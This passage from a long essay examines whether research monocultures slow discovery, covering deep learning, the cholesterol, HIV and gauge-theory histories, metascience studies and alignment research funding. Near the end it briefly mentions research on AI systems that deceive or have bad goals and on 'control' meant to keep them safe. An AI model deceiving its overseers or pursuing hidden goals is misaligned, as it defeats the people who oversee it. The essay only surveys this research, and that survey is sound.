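Both sides can therefore claim some support. Sutton's general claim did well, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both turn computation into better results. The critics were right that making the models of 2023 bigger was not enough. Marcus argues that systems that write and run code combine neural networks with symbols, as he had recommended. Whether the AAAI respondents' doubts about "current approaches" were justified depends partly on whether reasoning models count as a current approach.

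### Criticisms that higher scores leave open

Some criticisms of the monoculture apply even if scores keep rising, including that nobody understands the models well. In a 2017 conference speech, the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because it worked without an adequate theory. LeCun replied that rejecting working methods for lack of a theory is like searching for lost keys only under a street light. His reply is a good defence of using the methods, but it does not explain why they work.

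Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but Koch and Peterson say that it has brought biologists no closer to knowing how proteins fold. Lotfi and colleagues make a related argument about AI, that a test can show whether a model solves a problem, but people must agree on what counts as safe or understandable before a test can measure either.

Another criticism is that models built in the same way may share flaws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using one model to check another is less useful if both tend to make the same mistakes,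 and a company that buys models from several suppliers may have less protection than it thinks.

The field's dependence on a few firms may grow as scaling succeeds, because each success gives companies a reason to spend sums that universities cannot match. Cheaper methods and openly released models help reduce this dependence by letting academics test ideas that once needed a company's computers. But academics who study a released model still depend on the company's choices of design, data and training.

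## Dominant hypotheses that proved right

Deep learning is a dominant approach that has largely succeeded. So have three older ideas whose supporters were also accused of enforcing an orthodoxy: that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, that HIV causes AIDS, and that gauge theories describe the forces between elementary particles.

### LDL cholesterol and heart disease

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood. According to the lipid hypothesis, they deposit it in artery walls, where it forms plaques that can cut off the heart's blood supply. *Landscape of Statin as a Cornerstone in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* traces this hypothesis to 1913, when Nikolai Anitschkow produced such plaques in rabbits by feeding them cholesterol. The American Heart Association accepted the hypothesis in 1961 and advised people at high risk to change their diets.

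The cholesterol hypothesis dominated official advice well before most practising doctors accepted it. Steinberg (2006), in *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part IV*, writes that most clinicians were still unpersuaded in the early 1980s, despite evidence from animals, populations and genetics. *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part III* (2005) suggests that one reason was the lack of a detailed account of how cholesterol damages arteries.

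NIH approved the protocol for a large test in 1972 and spent $142 million on it, about $37,000 per participant, according to *Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial (CPPT)*, the record kept by its heart institute, NHLBI. Twelve clinics recruited 3,806 healthy middle-aged men with high cholesterol and randomly assigned them to a cholesterol-lowering resin or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years.

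*The Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial results* (1984) reports that LDL fell 12.6 per cent more with the resin than with the placebo. Over seven years, 7 per cent of the men on the resin had a heart attack or died of heart disease, against 8.6 per cent of those on the placebo. This is a relative reduction of 19 per cent, but about 63 men had to take the resin for seven years to prevent one such event. NIH then made lowering cholesterol a national goal. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics*, by present-day sceptics, argues that the trial's leaders exaggerated the benefit by promoting the relative figures.

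Sceptics' stronger objection at the time was that treated men did not live longer. In the 1984 trial, 68 men died in the treated group and 71 in the placebo group. *Lowering cholesterol concentrations and mortality* (1990) pooled six trials with 24,847 men and found no effect on total deaths. Fewer treated men died of heart disease, but more died from accidents, suicide or violence.

Davey Smith and Pekkanen (1992), in *Should there be a moratorium on the use of cholesterol lowering drugs?*, analysed drug trials separately from diet trials. In the drug trials, treatment lowered the odds of dying of heart disease by 28 per cent but raised the odds of dying of other causes by 59 per cent. Much of the excess came from a trial of the drug clofibrate, in which 128 treated men died compared with 87 in the control group. They recommended that most people wait for the results of large trials of a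 new class of drugs, the statins.

*Cholesterol lowering trials in coronary heart disease* (1992) found that scientists cited trials supporting the hypothesis that lowering cholesterol prevents heart disease almost six times as often as other trials. Such selective citation is the most typical complaint about a research monoculture. The paper concluded that lowering cholesterol was unlikely to prevent heart disease.

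The complaint about citations may have been fair, but the conclusion was wrong. The early trials were too small, and their drugs too weak, to show an effect on total deaths. With 139 deaths in the 1984 trial, two groups at equal risk would typically differ by about 12 deaths by chance. The resin group had 12 fewer coronary deaths and 9 more deaths from other causes, so the trial could not show whether the resin caused the extra deaths.

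Two members of the steering committee of a trial already under way in Scandinavia signed *Cholesterol and total mortality* (Collins, Keech and colleagues, 1992), a letter subtitled "need for larger trials". The trial's report, *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease* (Pedersen, Kjekshus and colleagues, 1994), cites the sceptics' papers at the start. The investigators chose death from any cause as the main outcome and planned to continue until 440 patients had died, which would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction in mortality.

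The statin simvastatin lowered LDL by 35 per cent, whereas most earlier treatments had lowered it by about 10. After a median of 5.4 years, 256 patients had died in the placebo group and 182 in the simvastatin group, a difference about three and a half times what chance would typically produce. Deaths from causes outside the heart and blood vessels numbered 49 in the placebo group and 46 in the simvastatin group, and violent deaths 7 and 6. The manufacturer, Merck, paid for the trial and Merck staff analysed the data, but independent committees monitored the deaths and classified the events without knowing who had received the drug.

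### Whether lower LDL predicts fewer heart attacks

LDL is a proxy measure, like brain amyloid. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration tested this proxy in *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol* (2010), which combined individual records from 26 statin trials with 169,138 participants. The group agreed its protocol before any of the trials reported results, so nobody could choose trials by their outcome. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL, major vascular events (mainly heart attacks, strokes and operations to reopen arteries) fell by 22 per cent and deaths from all causes by 10 per cent. Cancer and other non-vascular deaths did not rise.

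If the effect is the same for each unit of LDL, a drug that lowers it by *d* mmol/L should reduce events by

1 − 0.78ᵈ

The table compares this prediction with five of the trials, using the annual event rates in *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol*.

| Trial and patients | LDL reduction (mmol/L) | Events per 100 patients a year, drug and control | Reduction seen (per cent) | Reduction predicted (per cent) |
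|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandinavian trial, heart disease | 1.77 | 5.4 and 8.2 | 34 | 36 |
| Heart Protection Study, mostly heart disease | 1.29 | 3.1 and 4.3 | 28 | 27 |
| GISSI-P, heart attack survivors | 0.35 | 5.4 and 6.1 | 11 | 8 |
| AURORA, kidney dialysis | 0.99 | 8.1 and 8.3 | 2 | 22 |
| GISSI-HF, heart failure | 0.92 | 2.2 and 2.2 | 0 | 20 |

The prediction uses an average that includes these trials, so some agreement is inevitable. But across the 21 trials that compared a statin with no statin, the size of the LDL reduction explained most of the differences in benefit. LDL reduction did not predict benefit in patients on dialysis or with heart failure, who often die of other kinds of heart trouble. Clofibrate had also lowered cholesterol, but deaths rose. LDL is therefore a good guide to what a statin will do for most patients, but a drug that lowers LDL is not necessarily safe.

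Genetics provided an independent test of the LDL hypothesis, as it had for amyloid. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that Black Americans with variants that disable the PCSK9 gene had 28 per cent less LDL and 88 per cent less coronary disease. Fewer than 100 participants carried the variants, so the second figure is imprecise, but it suggests that low LDL from birth helps far more than a few years of treatment. According to *Ezetimibe and Improving Cardiovascular Outcomes*, genetic studies and drug trials consistently show the same kind of relationship between LDL and risk. In 2017 a European consensus statement based on more than 200 studies concluded that LDL causes the disease.

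*In the wake of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study trial* notes that more than 20 years passed between Akira Endo's discoveries about the first statin and the first trial of whether a statin prevented disease and death. But the sceptics got a proper hearing, since the *British Medical Journal* printed their main papers and the Scandinavian trial answered the question they had asked.

### HIV and AIDS

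HIV became the accepted cause of AIDS much faster. Doctors first described the disease in 1981, French researchers isolated the virus in 1983, and most specialists accepted it as the cause within a year or two. In a 1987 article, the Berkeley molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued that the virus was "not sufficient to cause AIDS". *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* dates the start of a real denial movement to that article. Duesberg, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and an expert on this family of viruses, argued that HIV infected too few immune cells to account for their loss and that recreational drugs were a more likely cause. He later also blamed AZT, the first AIDS drug.

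The dominant theory, that HIV causes AIDS, made predictions that could be tested quickly. One was that screening donated blood for HIV would stop people catching AIDS from transfusions. American blood banks began screening in 1985, and new cases from transfusion almost disappeared.

Duesberg's own theory was testable too. Martin Schechter and colleagues in Vancouver followed 715 gay men for a median of more than eight years and reported in 1993 that all 136 who developed AIDS had HIV antibodies beforehand. None of the 350 men without antibodies developed it, even though most of them had used recreational drugs. In Britain, Sarah Darby and colleagues studied men with severe haemophilia, who need injections of a clotting protein made from donated blood. The annual death rate stayed at about 8 per 1,000 among those without HIV but reached 81 per 1,000 among those with it by the early 1990s,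 although both groups received similar treatment. Researchers also found that the lymph nodes contained large amounts of virus and that infected cells were dying and being replaced rapidly, which answered Duesberg's objection about the number of infected cells.

Evidence from treatment was less convincing at first. In an early trial of AZT, 19 patients on placebo died within months, compared with one on the drug, but the benefit faded as the virus became resistant. The Concorde trial then gave AZT early to people who had HIV but no symptoms. AZT raised their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, but after three years 92 per cent were alive, compared with 94 per cent of those who waited. The CD4 count was a misleading proxy for the drug's effect on survival, and dissenters could point to a failed trial.

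In 1996 doctors began combining three drugs, usually including a new type that blocks an enzyme the virus needs to mature. In a trial of 1,156 patients, 6 per cent of those on three drugs developed AIDS or died, against 11 per cent of those on two. AIDS deaths in the United States fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to fewer than 20,000 in 1998. Doctors could also measure the amount of virus in the blood, which predicted a patient's prospects much better than the CD4 count had in Concorde. By then NIH was spending more than a billion dollars a year on AIDS, and several companies were developing similar drugs because researchers agreed on the target.

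Leading journals published Duesberg's arguments at first, and *Science* printed a debate in 1988, but he later lost his main NIH grant and journals grew unwilling to print his replies. Kalichman (2015), in *Commentary on "Questioning the HIV–AIDS Hypothesis"*, compares HIV denial to believing that the Earth is flat, and says that editors who published it by mistake have usually issued retractions or corrections. That is a harsh standard for a scientist who is merely wrong, though it was easier to defend in 2015 than in 1987 because much more evidence that HIV causes AIDS had accumulated by then.

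The dissent did most harm in South Africa. On the charitable reading in *Mono-Causal and Multi-Causal Theories of Disease*, President Thabo Mbeki's doubts came from wanting to know why AIDS was so much more common in southern Africa and among the poor. The virus alone does not explain this, so concentrating on it may have led researchers to neglect the social conditions that help it spread. But those conditions are no reason to withhold drugs that work against HIV.

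*HIV Denial in the Internet Era* (Smith and Novella, 2007) reports that in 2000 Mbeki, who got some of his ideas from the internet, convened a panel to discuss the cause of AIDS, with Duesberg as a member. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which stated that HIV causes AIDS. According to *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker*, Mbeki's government dismissed the declaration, and his health minister promoted diets and alternative medicines.

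*Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* reports that most scientists blame South African government policy from 2000 to 2005 for at least 330,000 deaths. That estimate depends on how many people the country could realistically have treated. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* cites a separate estimate that providing antiretroviral drugs from 1998 would have prevented 171,000 infections. Duesberg was not the only influence on the policy. *Emergence of universal antiretroviral therapy coverage in South Africa* reports that before Mbeki became president, officials resisted the drugs and he was enthusiastic about an untested local remedy.

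### Gauge theory and the Standard Model

In a gauge theory, the equations stay the same when certain internal quantities are changed independently at every point in space and time, which requires fields that carry forces. In 1967 Steven Weinberg proposed a gauge theory of electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, and Abdus Salam soon proposed the same theory. It built on earlier work by Sheldon Glashow and used a mechanism suggested by Peter Higgs and others to give the force carriers mass. Physicists paid little attention to Weinberg's paper until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft showed that theories of this kind give finite, usable answers.

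The theory predicted "neutral currents", in which a neutrino bounces off another particle without changing its identity. Nobody had seen any, and rival theories did not include them. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, reported them in 1973. A group at Fermilab near Chicago first seemed to confirm the result, then doubted it, then confirmed it in 1974. The first serious test came about six years after Weinberg's paper, and only two years after most physicists began to pay attention to the theory.

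Neutral currents also measured the theory's "mixing angle", θ, which sets how the two forces combine. The masses of the W and Z particles, which carry the weak force, then follow almost without further choices. In units of GeV, roughly the mass of a proton, the simplest version of the theory gives

W mass ≈ 37.3 / sin θ

Z mass = W mass / cos θ

Experiments put sin²θ, where θ is the weak mixing angle, at about 0.23. From this value, electroweak theory predicts masses of 78 GeV for the W boson and 89 GeV for the Z boson, and small quantum corrections raise each by two or three GeV. CERN converted an accelerator to look for the particles and found both in 1983. Their measured masses are now 80.4 and 91.2 GeV.

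In 1976 and 1977, groups in Oxford and Seattle looked for a slight left-right asymmetry in bismuth atoms and found much less than the theory predicted. In 1978 an experiment at Stanford's accelerator found the expected asymmetry in scattered electrons, about one part in 10,000, and most physicists treated the matter as settled. The sociologist Andrew Pickering argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that they could reasonably have believed the atomic results instead, and chose the results that suited the theory. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that the atomic experiments were inconsistent with one another and hard to interpret. Later atomic measurements agreed with the theory, which supports Franklin's view of the evidence, though physicists had already made up their minds.

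Gauge theory also displaced other approaches. In the 1960s many theorists had given up on field theories of the force inside atomic nuclei and preferred the "bootstrap", in which no particle is more fundamental than any other. Interest in the bootstrap collapsed after 1973, when a gauge theory explained that force as well. Early string theory, which had grown out of the bootstrap, was also displaced. The experiments justified the change, but people later found some of the displaced ideas useful.

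The Higgs boson took much longer to find. Higgs described it in 1964, but the theory did not predict its mass, so a failed search at one energy could not rule it out. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker showed that if the mass were much above 1,000 GeV, the theory would give probabilities greater than one at high energies unless some new force took over. A machine that explored the whole range would therefore find either the Higgs boson or whatever replaced it. CERN's LHC, which cost billions of dollars, could do this. In 2012 two collaborations of about 3,000 scientists each, using separate detectors, announced the discovery of a particle with a mass of about 125 GeV.

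Not every extension of the theory succeeded. In 1974 Glashow and Howard Georgi proposed a larger gauge theory that included the nuclear force and implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of around 10³¹ years. A tank of water containing 10³³ protons should then show about 100 decays a year. Detectors of that size found none in the early 1980s, which refuted the simplest version of their theory. In the original Standard Model, neutrinos had no mass, and physicists had to amend it after experiments showed in 1998 that neutrinos have some.

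### When concentration paid

Time to a first test does not separate the successes from the other cases very well.

| Idea | Proposed | First major test that could count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol | 1913 | Clofibrate trial, 1978 | Fewer heart attacks, more deaths |
| HIV | 1983 | Blood screening, from 1985 | Transfusion cases almost stopped |
| Electroweak gauge theory | 1967 | Neutral currents, 1973 | Found, after a dispute |
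| Amyloid | 1992 | Semagacestat trials, 2010 | Patients got worse |
| String theory | 1984 | None | None |

Gauge theory and the hypothesis that HIV causes AIDS passed hard tests within a few years. The cholesterol hypothesis waited decades for such a test and then had a mixed result, as the amyloid hypothesis did later. A sceptic in 1992 could have described the cholesterol hypothesis much as critics have described the amyloid hypothesis. Drugs had lowered cholesterol in trials, but patients had not lived longer, and defenders said that the drugs had done too little. Genetic evidence was strong for both hypotheses, so it cannot explain why they turned out differently.

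Later results for cholesterol were larger and more consistent than those for amyloid. If earlier cholesterol drugs had been too weak, a stronger one should save lives, and the Scandinavian researchers could calculate how many deaths they needed to count to test this. The statin in their trial cut deaths by 30 per cent, and other statins gave benefits roughly in proportion to the LDL they removed. Amyloid researchers also developed stronger drugs, but clearing most of the plaque only modestly slowed patients' decline. If treating amyloid before symptoms appear works much better, the two cases will look more alike.

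Concentrating effort helped most clearly when it made possible a test that scattered efforts could not have run. Nobody could have found the Higgs boson with ten accelerators, each a tenth as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider. If the Scandinavian researchers had split their patients among ten unconnected trials, each would have had about 26 deaths on placebo and 18 on simvastatin, a difference that often arises by chance. Researchers can pool small trials, as the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists did with large ones, but only if someone plans for it and the trials are similar.

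These large projects did not require everyone to agree. While NIH was testing the cholesterol hypothesis, heart researchers were also studying smoking and blood pressure. The LHC had two general-purpose detectors so that two collaborations could check each other's results. At CERN and in the Scandinavian trial, much of the money went to testing whether the leading idea was true, and doubters could use the results. The three cases are successes chosen with hindsight, so they cannot show how often such spending is worthwhile.

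String theory differs most from all three, because no amount of concentrated research could have produced a comparable test. Physicists detected the Higgs boson 48 years after it was predicted, but the Standard Model passed other tests in the meantime, and they knew roughly how powerful a machine they needed. To probe strings of the expected size directly, they would need collisions about a million billion times as energetic as those at the LHC.

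## Evidence across many fields on whether concentration slows discovery

The history of a single field can show how one approach came to dominate and what happened next, but not whether the dominance caused what happened. The amyloid hypothesis and string theory are well known partly because critics thought they had gone wrong, so they may not be typical. Nobody can know how either field would have developed if funding in the 1990s had been spread more widely. Some researchers have therefore compared thousands of fields or claims at once. They found signs that newcomers and independent checks matter, but none of them measured one approach's share of a field.

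### How chosen cases mislead

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that 40 of 100 fields have a dominant approach and the other 60 have several competing ones.

| | Stalled | Made progress |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant approach | 10 | 30 |
| Several approaches | 15 | 45 |

A quarter of the fields in each row stalled, so dominance made no difference. But stalled fields with a dominant approach make better stories, because they have dissenters to interview and leaders to blame. Suppose journalists and historians write about eight of the ten stalled fields in the first row and three of the 15 in the second. Then eight of the 11 famous failures, or 73 per cent, had a dominant approach, and someone who knows only these stories will think dominance is dangerous. Famous successes of dominant approaches, such as the cholesterol hypothesis and gauge theory, create the opposite bias.

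Even a complete count can mislead, because a hard problem can cause both crowding and failure. When nobody can test rival theories, a field makes little progress and has little reason to move money away from the leading theory. Suppose half of the 100 fields have hard problems and 60 per cent of them stall, while the other half have easier problems and 10 per cent of them stall. If 30 of the hard fields but only ten of the easier ones have a dominant approach, 48 per cent of the dominated fields will stall, compared with 27 per cent of the others, even though dominance again does no harm. Success can also cause dominance, since a fruitful approach attracts people, as plate tectonics did.

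A good test would use fields chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, measure the leading approach's share in each, and measure later discoveries by something other than the field's own citations. It would also need an event that changed the balance among a field's approaches for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects, and the early death of a leading scientist comes close to that.

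### Subfields that lost a star scientist

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Later studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) then tested a related idea about ordinary research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, that a leading scientist's presence keeps other people out of a field.

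"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" identified 12,935 elite life scientists by their grants, citations, patents and honours, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these 452 scientists' laboratories published in the scientist's last five years, software collected the papers on the most similar topics, without using data on citations or collaborations. Each collection counted as one subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields with a median of 58 papers at the time of the death. The study compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. Publication in the two groups followed similar paths before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the later differences.

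Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 21 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. These other scientists published only about three papers a year in an average subfield, so the rise amounts to one extra paper every three or four years. But the extra papers from these scientists were unusually influential. The number of their papers that later ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the less-cited half hardly changed. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas, and their work did not necessarily overturn what the star had believed.

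The stars rarely kept people out by formal means. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review committee and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, which fits Li's remark about fields that look "clubby". After a star died, outsiders' papers rose by 13 per cent if the star had more citations than the median star, and by only 4 per cent otherwise.

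One comparison by Azoulay and colleagues comes closer to measuring a monoculture. They ranked subfields by how similar the papers were, as a sign of how far researchers agreed on questions and methods. After a highly cited star died, outsiders published 22 per cent more papers in subfields where papers were less alike, and 7 per cent more where they were more alike. This fits the idea that agreement discourages newcomers, but they report that the difference is not statistically significant. The subfields with more similar papers may also have differed in other ways.

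The study is good evidence that fame deters newcomers, but only indirect evidence about whether dominant approaches do. A star may lead a minority approach, and when one supporter of a dominant approach dies, the others remain. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, so the result does not show that science must wait for older leaders to die.

It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues call the implications for society "ambiguous" and suggest that gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions. They warn against applying the result to fields that depend on expensive equipment, where insiders are probably more likely to take over.

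### Large fields and their most-cited papers

A field can also concentrate its attention on a few papers without any one person causing it. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they listed the 50 most-cited papers and compared their order with the next year's. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Chu and Evans estimated that this correlation rises from 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000.

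The most-cited papers also receive a larger share of citations as a field grows. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when researchers published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when they published 100,000.

Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Overloaded readers understand new work by relating it to famous papers, so authors have a reason to cite those papers and avoid ideas that do not fit them. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none has time to build a following. In a field of 1,000 papers a year, a paper that reached the top 0.1 per cent by citations typically took nine years to do so, but in a field of 100,000 the few that succeeded took less than a year. This suggests that ideas in large fields do not rise by spreading gradually from reader to reader.

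Large fields also tend to be old. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares each subject with itself over time and allows for the calendar year. With those adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing does. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000, which is two tenfold increases, would add 0.18, a little over a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. The rest may reflect the passage of time or lasting differences between subjects.

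Chance could account for some of it too. If the leading papers in a small field get about ten citations a year each, random variation of about three either way, or 30 per cent, can easily reorder them. At 1,000 citations a year, the variation is only about 3 per cent.

Chu and Evans admit that they cannot directly rule out the reverse explanation, in which a new field tries several directions, settles on a fruitful set of ideas, and grows because those ideas are good. They reasonably doubt that one set of ideas could remain the best basis for research for many decades, but the citation data cannot confirm this.

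A field can also have a stable list of famous papers without having a dominant approach. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year from 1982 described a way to measure small amounts of protein, a method that biologists with rival theories can use. Chu and Evans concede that molecular biology has hardly stagnated. Conversely, a small field can have a dominant approach, as quantum gravity does.

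Their evidence on new ideas uses a measure of disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if most later papers that cite it do not also cite the earlier work it relied on. About 49 per cent of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13 per cent in fields with 100,000. But this measure also falls if authors list more references, because later papers are then more likely to cite the earlier work too. It describes how scientists cite, and a field that builds steadily on a correct theory would score badly.

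The supplement's most useful finding for anyone who wants to change a field may be that experienced researchers change what they cite as the field grows. In electrical engineering, when the field's output was ten times larger, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to choose a paper from the top 1 per cent for any given citation. The field's size when the author started work mattered much less. Retirement alone would not undo the concentration, because newcomers and veterans both respond to the number of papers being published.

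### Overlapping teams and replication

Concentration may also let mistakes survive if the people who check a result share methods and colleagues with the people who found it. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, looked for this in 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene. They compared the claims with data from a large American programme in which robots tested many drugs on human cells, and counted a claim as replicated if the robots' result went in the same direction.

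Only 55.6 per cent of the claims replicated, compared with about 50.3 per cent expected by chance. The rate was 60.4 per cent for effects that held up across different cell types, doses and lengths of exposure. The researchers could not tell whether later teams were independent when only one paper supported a claim, so they then focused on 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the robots' data.

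They measured how centralised the work on each claim was with the Gini coefficient of the number of papers per author. It is 0 if every author worked on the same number of papers and rises as a few people appear on more of them. In one of their examples, a small group had written most of the ten papers on a claim, and the coefficient was 0.28. In another, six papers were spread more evenly among their authors, and it was 0.12.

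The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times the odds for the least centralised. If, for example, 75 per cent of the least centralised claims replicated, about 52 per cent of the most centralised would, which is hardly better than chance. Claims also replicated more often when the papers behind them had different authors, used different methods or drew on different earlier work. But these features tended to occur together, and they made little further difference once the researchers allowed for centralisation and the amount of published support. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of using the same methods from that of working with the same people.

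Agreement between related teams was a poor sign that they were right. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author and 88.9 per cent if they did not. We would expect this from Zollman's simulations of scientists who share evidence, but authors who publish repeatedly may also just run their experiments the same way each time.

The result is an association, and weak claims may become centralised because they are weak. If other laboratories try to confirm a claim, find nothing and do not publish, only the original team's papers remain. The robots' measurements also contain errors, although Danchev and colleagues argue that the expectations of a scientific community did not influence the measurements.

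The communities in this study were also small, often just a few teams working on one drug and one gene. A field with a single dominant approach may contain hundreds of independent teams that each get their facts right. Many laboratories could confirm, with different methods, that mice with a mutated APP gene develop plaques, and all still be wrong that removing plaques will help patients. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2019), a simulation study, similarly concludes that a result can be confirmed repeatedly even when scientists haven't converged on the truth. The replication study therefore supports having independent teams more clearly than having rival theories.

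### AI tools and the choice of topics

A popular tool could narrow a field by drawing scientists towards the questions it handles well, as Messeri and Crockett feared AI would. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and human experts checked a sample of its decisions. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75 per cent of the total. Most of the evidence concerns older machine learning methods, and the results for recent generative AI are preliminary.

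The study used software that represents each paper as a point in a space, with papers on similar subjects close together. To compare breadth, it drew equal-sized random batches of AI papers and other papers and measured the area each batch covered. At the median, the AI batches covered 4.63 per cent less area. AI papers were narrower in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

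Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI needs data, so scientists use it where plenty of data already exist. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers used. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Successful scientists may adopt AI sooner, but a gap remained among scientists with similar early careers. Using AI could therefore help individual scientists while narrowing what they study collectively, much as shared AI advice could in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations.

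The measurements do not show that science as a whole has narrowed, although the paper's abstract says that AI "shrinks" the range of topics. They compare AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1 per cent of the total. If other scientists carry on as before, an extra paper on a well-studied protein does not reduce the range of topics. Science would narrow only if AI papers replaced more varied ones, and Bekkerman and colleagues' comparison of physics papers gave little sign of that. Papers that share any tool may also resemble one another more than papers chosen at random, so part of the 4.63 per cent may not be specific to AI.

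Research topics were concentrated before AI tools became common. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018) reports that biologists neglect highly promising human genes that they could study with existing methods, and that the pattern was visible by about 2000. Its suggested causes include how much scientists already know about a gene, the availability of laboratory materials, grants, and the career prospects of junior researchers. Well-studied genes have the most data, so AI tools could strengthen this preference.

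## Alignment research and the risk of settling on one way to divide the problem

Alignment research relies on a few large funders and employers, and most of its published work tests models in similar ways. There is less evidence that it has also settled on one way of dividing the problem, such as into outer and inner alignment. A field that divides its problem in only one way may not recognise a problem at all, whereas having too few methods may leave it unable to solve one it has recognised.

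### Money, people and papers

The main charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025 and 75 worth $240.6 million so far in 2026, according to Manifund, a platform that helps donors fund projects. The public list leaves out some of the largest grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety research group. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

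Another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, distributed $34 million in its 2025 round, of which 86 per cent, or about $29 million, went to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That is about 9 per cent of what Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists for the same year. If these two were the only donors, the effective number of funders would be 1.2. The true number is higher because there are other donors, and governments and companies also pay for safety research. It is hard to say how much higher, because *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which collects such figures, warns that many are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice.

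These charity figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Only a few companies can train the largest models, so they decide who can study those models closely. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which sorts events in the field's history by research direction, finds that work has become concentrated around a handful of organisations, with Anthropic the most connected.

The field is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while people in non-technical work such as policy rose from 100 to 500. Commenters questioned how the estimate treats company laboratories, so the totals are rough. But the field seems to have become more varied in at least one respect, since the share of technical researchers fell from three-quarters to a little over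 half.

The best count of papers is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72 per cent were on three subjects: interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (422); and training models to behave as intended (398).

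The effective numbers below are calculated from Silva and Oduro's counts.

| How the 2,182 papers are sorted | Largest share (per cent) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 19 subfields | 35 | 4.9 |
| Seven groups of subfields | 36 | 4.1 |
| Papers that use automated scores, and all others | 94 | 1.1 |

Alignment research is fairly varied in subject for a field of its size, but it is close to a monoculture in the type of evidence it uses. About 1 per cent of the papers studied people, and 0.8 per cent drew on systems already in use.

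These figures cover conference papers but not company reports or online essays, where some subjects may be more common. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or "control" (keeping a system safe even if it has bad goals), although these subjects feature heavily in public debate about AI. Silva and Oduro sorted papers by title and abstract alone and gave each paper one main subject, so an interpretability paper aimed at detecting deception would count only as interpretability.

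### Many decompositions, one kind of object

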